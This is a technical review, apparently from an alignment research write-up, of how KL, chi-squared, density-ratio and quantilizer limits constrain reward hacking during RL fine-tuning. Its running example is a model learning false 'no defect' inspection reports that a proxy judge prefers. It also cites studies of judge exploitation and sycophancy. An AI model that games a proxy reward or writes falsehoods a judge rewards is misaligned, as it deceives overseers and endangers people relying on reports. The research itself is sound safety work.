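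In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* removed the uncertainty about whether training had reached the best policy by calculating the tilted policy's gold score and KL divergence directly from 8,192 sampled responses to each of 128 prompts. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold scores. As the number of comparisons used to train the proxy rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

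The study also derives a limit on the average gain in gold reward for an idealised case with normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. A budget above ln(1 + 2pM) doesn't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to use the extra budget well. If p is 0.01, this threshold is 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000.

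A developer who followed this guidance would choose a larger KL budget as the proxy improved. If the reference policy writes a particular falsehood once in 1,000 answers, a budget of 2.6 nats allows the trained policy to write it in about 47% of answers, and 8.7 nats is more than enough to allow it in every answer. The budget that gives the best average quality can therefore be much too large to rule out a rare falsehood that the proxy still prefers.

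An average gold score can also hide such a falsehood. Suppose training improves the wording of every inspection report, which adds 0.5 to its gold score, and a false all-clear subtracts 5. If 1% of prompts concern cracked vessels and the model gives a false all-clear on 96% of those, the falsehoods lower the average by only about 0.05, and the curve still shows a gain of about 0.45. If the gold reward model also scores the false report as though it were true, the curve may not show any harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture cases in which human raters choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

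### Has anyone measured both falsehood and divergence?

Best-of-n experiments provide the closest evidence, because n limits the KL divergence even if nobody measures it. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a judge chose among up to 20 answers to programming questions. Without a critic, as n increased, the judge approved the chosen answers more often, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. The divergence at n = 20 is at most ln 20 − 19/20, or about 2.05 nats, so a small total divergence was enough to make the answers more persuasive and less accurate. But the experiment used only 10 questions. Shapira and colleagues' best-of-n tests of sycophancy limit divergence in a similar way, but they measured agreement with the user.

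| Study | Measure of truth or quality | Total KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Correctness and human approval | Not reported |
| Kenton and colleagues | Correct final answers | Not reported |
| Wells and colleagues | Correct final answers | Not reported |
| Gould and colleagues | Correct programs | At most 2.05 nats |
| Gao and colleagues | Score from a larger reward model | Measured or calculated from n |
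| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Score from a larger reward model | Calculated from samples |
| Cohen and colleagues | Silence and overall quality | Capped at 10 or 20 nats |

None of these studies tracks how often a model produces one consequential falsehood as total KL divergence grows during reinforcement learning. The studies of correctness also count all errors together, so their results can't distinguish a rare error that became common from many common errors that each became slightly more frequent. These two changes would require very different amounts of KL divergence.

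The sampling method in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* could fill part of this gap if researchers labelled each response as true or false on the crucial claim. They could then calculate the tilted policy's falsehood rate and divergence at every β. A one-in-1,000 falsehood would appear about eight times among 8,192 responses to a prompt, so pooling many prompts would give a rough estimate. A one-in-a-million falsehood would appear for fewer than 1% of prompts, so researchers would need far more samples or a way to elicit it.

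## Would a different limit work better, and what would it cost?

Capping the density ratio, the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability, would keep a rare falsehood rare far more effectively than limiting KL divergence. But it would equally keep a rare correct answer rare, and a cap on whole reports would also forbid harmless changes of wording.

### The price of one falsehood under four limits

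At β = 0.05, the best policy in the inspection example raises the false "no defect" from 0.1% of reports to 96%, which takes 6.4 nats of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1

If a policy changes only the balance between false and accurate reports, raising the falsehood's probability from p to q gives a chi-squared divergence of (q−p)²/(p(1−p)), which is 914 here. The largest density ratio is 957. Total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, is 0.96. The table shows the divergence required to reach the same 96% from other starting probabilities.

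| Reference probability | Total variation | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 4.2 | 91 | 96 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.4 | 914 | 957 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.96 | 13.0 | 915,000 | 957,000 |

Making the falsehood a thousand times rarer would double the KL divergence it requires and multiply the last two values by a thousand. Total variation would barely change. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. With a limit of 0.1, a policy could write its highest-scoring report 10% of the time even if the reference policy never wrote it.

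Any policy with a chi-squared divergence of at most 1.72 also has a KL divergence of at most 1 nat, so the chi-squared limit is stricter. It lets the one-in-a-thousand falsehood reach 4.2% of reports, compared with 22% under the 1-nat limit, and the one-in-a-million falsehood reach 0.13%, compared with 9.5%.

A density-ratio cap of 10 limits these falsehoods to 1% and 0.001% of reports, however much the judge prefers them. A KL penalty with β = 0.22 would also limit the more common one to 1%, but only because the judge's preference for it is 0.5. If the preference were 1, that falsehood would appear in 9% of reports.

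### Chi-squared penalties and occupancy measures

Developers can also use chi-squared divergence as a penalty. If the objective subtracts λχ² from the expected reward, the best falsehood rate in the inspection example is

q = p + Δ p(1−p) / (2λ)

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.05, the rate is 0.6%, and halving λ raises it to 1.1%. The values of λ and β aren't directly comparable, but the falsehood rate now rises in proportion to Δ/λ instead of exponentially.

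Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee for a related penalty. They assume that the proxy reward used in training has a positive correlation r with the true reward, measured on the reference policy's behaviour. If both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × { proxy gain − √[ (1−r²) χ² ] }

The proof uses the part of the proxy reward that the true reward doesn't explain. This part has variance 1−r² under the reference policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average can't change by more than the square-root term. If training makes the right side positive, the true reward must have risen.

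A judge can score a rare falsehood higher and still satisfy the assumption. Suppose clearer reports get higher scores and are more valuable, and differences in clarity give both score and value a standard deviation of 0.1. A false all-clear adds 0.5 to the score and subtracts 1 from the value. Because false reports are so rare, the correlation between score and value is still 0.89. Giving a false all-clear in 96% of reports would raise the average score by 4.7 standard deviations, but the penalty would be 13.5, so a policy that made only this change would do worse than the reference.

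Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend that the penalty compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy gets into each situation as well as what it does there. Ordinary KL penalties compare only the policies' action probabilities in each situation. In a simulated diabetes task, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, and one policy learned to give slightly less of it. Its action probabilities stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

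The researchers tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. They tried a range of weights for each method and reported the best, which a developer couldn't identify without access to the true reward. The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one of which ignored actions.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
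|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

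Switching from action distributions to occupancy measures usually helped more than switching from KL to chi-squared. But a chatbot that writes one answer takes a single action, so penalties on action distributions and occupancy measures coincide. They would differ for an agent that uses tools over many turns.

For the chatbot, chi-squared improved on the reference by 0.57 and KL by 0.44, a small difference given the KL results' standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. Xu, Kang and colleagues also found no clear advantage in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). They reimplemented a chi-squared method that trains directly on preferences, and its summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, against 40.2% for PPO with a KL penalty. On film reviews, the chi-squared method scored slightly higher, 92.8 to 91.8. Both studies measured average quality, which a rare falsehood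 hardly affects, so neither tested the main reason for using chi-squared here.

### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a method that caps the density ratio directly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent she named a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% of the distribution, so no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was in the reference distribution.

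The bound on harm follows in one line. If π(y) is at most 10 π_ref(y) for every output, and the loss L(y) is never negative, then

E_π[L] = Σ π(y) L(y) ≤ 10 Σ π_ref(y) L(y) = 10 E_{π_ref}[L]

In the inspection example, false all-clears cost $10,000 per report under the reference policy. A 0.1-quantilizer would raise that at most tenfold, to $100,000, while the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 raises it to $9.6 million. The quantilizer's bound holds for any loss with a finite average under the reference policy, including heavy-tailed losses for which a KL limit gives no bound. A chi-squared limit falls between the two, because it bounds the average loss only if the loss has a finite standard deviation under the reference policy.

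A 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A policy with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats but no cap on the density ratio could write the falsehood in 43% of reports, compared with at most 1% for the quantilizer.

Developers can approximate a quantilizer without training the model. They could generate 100 reports and return one at random from the ten that the judge scores highest. On average, 0.1 reports per batch would contain the one-in-a-thousand falsehood, and each report has at most a 10% chance of being returned, so the system would return the falsehood at most 1% of the time. Best-of-10 sampling gives the same limit, but it always returns the report that the judge scores highest.

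The cap has to cover the whole task. Suppose an accident requires errors in three separate documents, and the reference policy makes each error independently 1% of the time. If a 0.1-quantilizer writes each document separately, it can raise the probability of each error to 10%, and the chance of all three rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions in the reference distribution tend to have extreme consequences.

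*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines proxy rewards that are too low instead of too high. It divides true performance into the proxy reward and an unstated part that the designer shows only through demonstrations. If the unstated part has an upper limit, a quantilizer gives the best worst-case guarantee. Without an upper limit, a few extremely good demonstrations can offset many bad ones in the average, and a quantilizer might select the bad ones. If the unstated part has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either copying the demonstrations or maximising the proxy reward. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying the demonstrations guarantees anything.

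Carey also tested quantilizers on modified versions of three games. In all three, the quantilizers beat agents trained to maximise the proxy reward. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, the strictest quantilizer also did substantially better than simple imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though Video Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of high-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the policies in the theorem.

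### Strict limits also forbid harmless wording

A cap on the density ratio of a whole report treats many small changes as severely as one large change. The slightly more formal wording described earlier raises the probability of the more formal of two words from 50% to 57% at each of 2,000 tokens. The largest density ratio at any token is 1.14, but the ratios multiply across tokens, so the largest ratio for the whole report is 1.14 to the power of 2,000, or about 10^114. The chi-squared divergence for the whole report is about 7 × 10^16, compared with 914 for the false sentence. The KL divergence is also higher for the formal wording than for the false sentence, but the difference is much smaller, at 20 nats compared with 6.4.

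If a judge rewards formality, a 0.1-quantilizer can raise the average share of formal words only from 50% to about 52%. Developers would probably find such a small change unacceptable in a product that needs a consistent tone. Chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate for long outputs. With the formal wording, density ratios often differ between reports by a factor of several hundred, so a few reports can dominate the average.

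### Limits on single tokens

If a cap prevented any token from becoming more than 1.2 times as likely, it would still allow the formal wording, but the false "no" could rise only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) uses this kind of limit on KL divergence to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted text. It combines a "safe" model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a more capable "risky" model that may have memorised protected books. At each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the risky model's while keeping the KL divergence from the safe model within an allowance. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. By the chain rule, if the allowances add up to at most K nats, the KL divergence from the safe model over the whole output is also at most K nats.

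The allowance at token t, counting from zero, is

k_t = max{ 0, (t+1)k − KL spent so far − prompt debt }

where k is the basic allowance per token. The prompt debt reduces the early allowances when the risky model finds parts of the prompt much more predictable than the safe model does, which suggests that it has memorised the source.

The method worked well in copyright tests, where He and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. At settings that removed at least 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the two models, web searches supported up to 53% of the claims in generated biographies. The safe model alone reached 9%, and the best competing method reached 44%. Generating text took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone.

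Unused allowance carries over, which seriously weakens this limit against false claims. Suppose the per-token allowance k is 0.1 nats and the two models agree on the first 69 tokens of an inspection report. At the 70th token, the policy has 7 nats available, enough to make "no" certain even if the honest model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A fixed cap of 0.1 nats at that token would limit the policy's probability of "no" to 3.7%.

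In the copyright tests, saving unused allowance gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than a fixed cap. That result may not apply to falsehoods, because copying a passage usually takes a run of tokens to which the safe model assigns low probability, while a false finding may need only one. The total allowances were also large compared with the inspection example. The experiments covered 200 tokens with k between 0.1 and 20, so even the smallest setting allowed 20 nats in total.

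He and colleagues also tried giving the risky model the whole budget at the start and switching to the safe model once it ran out. This performed worse than accumulating the budget token by token. It would be especially risky if the report made a false claim early, because the safe model might then continue as if the claim were true. Another variant limited the largest density ratio at each token instead of the KL divergence. It produced a better trade-off for fluency and a worse one for factual accuracy.

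A fixed cap on per-token KL divergence fails when a false impression depends on many small choices. Suppose a report misleads its reader by never mentioning a crack. At each of 70 points, the reference policy has a 9.4% chance of starting to describe the crack, so it leaves it out of only about one report in 1,000. To leave it out every time, the trained policy has to raise the probability of writing something else from 90.6% to 100% at each point. The KL divergence at each point is then just under 0.1 nats, so a cap of 0.1 nats per token would allow this.

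A cap on the claim would close this gap by counting every way of conveying that the vessel is sound, including silence about the crack. The claim's frequency could then rise at most tenfold, while the rest of the report could change freely. But someone has to identify the crucial claim in advance and recognise its paraphrases. Developers would need thousands of reference reports to estimate a rate of one in 1,000 directly.

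### A reference policy that asks for help

All the limits above assume a good reference policy. Cohen and colleagues would replace that policy with their imitator, which can ask for help. The imitator starts with many models of how a trusted person behaves, watches the person, and keeps the models that remain plausible. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

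Suppose three plausible models of an engineer give a false "no defect" probabilities of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in a million. The imitator gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it, which is one in a million for the falsehood and 99.9% for the true finding. It asks the engineer in the remaining 0.1% of cases. Making the falsehood certain then takes 13.8 nats, compared with 6.9 under the first model alone. If any plausible model gave the falsehood a probability of zero, no finite KL budget would allow it.

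When the true model of the person is among the models kept as plausible, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the person therefore can't exceed its divergence from the imitator, a guarantee that ordinary imitation lacks. A developer can make this guarantee hold with high probability by keeping enough models, but this means asking more questions.

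In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues prove that these questions become rarer over time. They also ran a toy simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The imitator considered about half a million models. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

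Nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. The proofs assume that the person's actual policy is among the models considered, which is rarely realistic, and the bounds on how often the imitator asks for help become very loose when that policy has a small prior probability. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, but they are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the trained models might miss the same possibility.

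Even a perfect version would use KL divergence. If real engineers write a false "no defect" once in 1,000 reports, a limit of 6.9 nats per report would still allow a model to write it every time.

### Rare truths cost as much as rare lies

None of these limits depends on whether an output is true. A model that finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts could find it in at most 1% of attempts under a density-ratio cap of 10, compared with 96% under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 and a reward gap of 0.5.

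The cap does less damage when someone can check the answers. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, compared with 26% at the original rate. The developer has to run more attempts but can still get the proof. With medical advice that nobody can verify quickly, the developer can't pick out the one good answer in a hundred, so a correct but unusual diagnosis stays rare.

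Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their method can also block real improvements. For any correlation between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy has a positive guaranteed gain. A developer who required such a guarantee would keep the reference policy and miss the improvement.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* gives some evidence that a KL penalty doesn't always involve such a steep trade-off. The paper varied the weight of the KL term in one of its training methods from 0.01 to 1. Without the term, the model exploited a flaw in the reward in 42% to 55% of cases. With it, the rate was at most 0.7% at every weight, except under one prompt that still produced the exploit 7.6% of the time at the smallest weight. Accuracy stayed close to the unpenalised run's at small weights and fell at larger ones. Exponential tilting predicts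 this, because once the weight is high enough to make the exploit rare, any further increase mainly suppresses useful changes.

A developer could also apply strict limits only where the judge is unreliable. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training diffusion models, is based on the observation that a proxy reward does no harm when it ranks two outputs in the same order as the true reward. In an inspection report, a developer might leave layout and grammar unrestricted and apply the limit only to the findings. This would preserve most useful learning if the developer already knows where the judge makes mistakes.

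### Repairing the reward instead

A better reward can lower the score of a false answer without making a correct one harder to learn. Critics and penalties for agreement are meant to do this, and Xu and colleagues propose a more general method. They train a reward model to be pessimistic, meaning it gives high scores only to answers its preference data support.

They start with an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps:

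1. Generate up to 64 answers to a prompt and select the one with the highest score.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a typical answer from the reference policy.
3. Keep the reward model accurate on the original human preferences, so that it doesn't simply give every selected answer a low score.

Xu and colleagues then used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model compared its summaries with human-written ones.

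| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the pessimistic reward model, the KL penalty was unnecessary and reduced summary quality. The best pessimistic result was only 0.6 percentage points above the best ordinary one, so the experiment shows that a better reward can replace the penalty, but not that it produces much better summaries. The advantage was larger on film reviews, where the experimenters had the true reward and the pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. Both tests used small models.

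*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports that its main method worked better than a KL penalty across several experiments. The method steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. It prevented a model from exploiting a language-model judge on mathematics problems.

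These repairs are less convincing for a rare falsehood. The one-in-a-thousand false "no defect" appears in only 6% of batches of 64 reports, and the one-in-a-million version in about one batch in 16,000. The pessimistic reward model would have few chances to learn to score it lower, though it might generalise from other errors. Pessimism also corrects mainly for missing data, so if the human raters preferred the false report, the third step would preserve their mistake. Without a KL penalty, the policy could then write the falsehood every time, since a divergence of 114 nats is far more than that requires.

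A cap is most useful against errors that the repair misses. In the earlier example, where the critic always exposed half of the false reports and never exposed the rest, the falsehood rate still reached 92%. A cap of 10 on the claim would have held it to 1%, even if nobody knew which reports the critic had missed. The cap would also prevent some learning. That loss would be acceptable in an inspection system whose reference policy is already right 999 times in 1,000, but not for a model learning mathematics from answers that a program can check.
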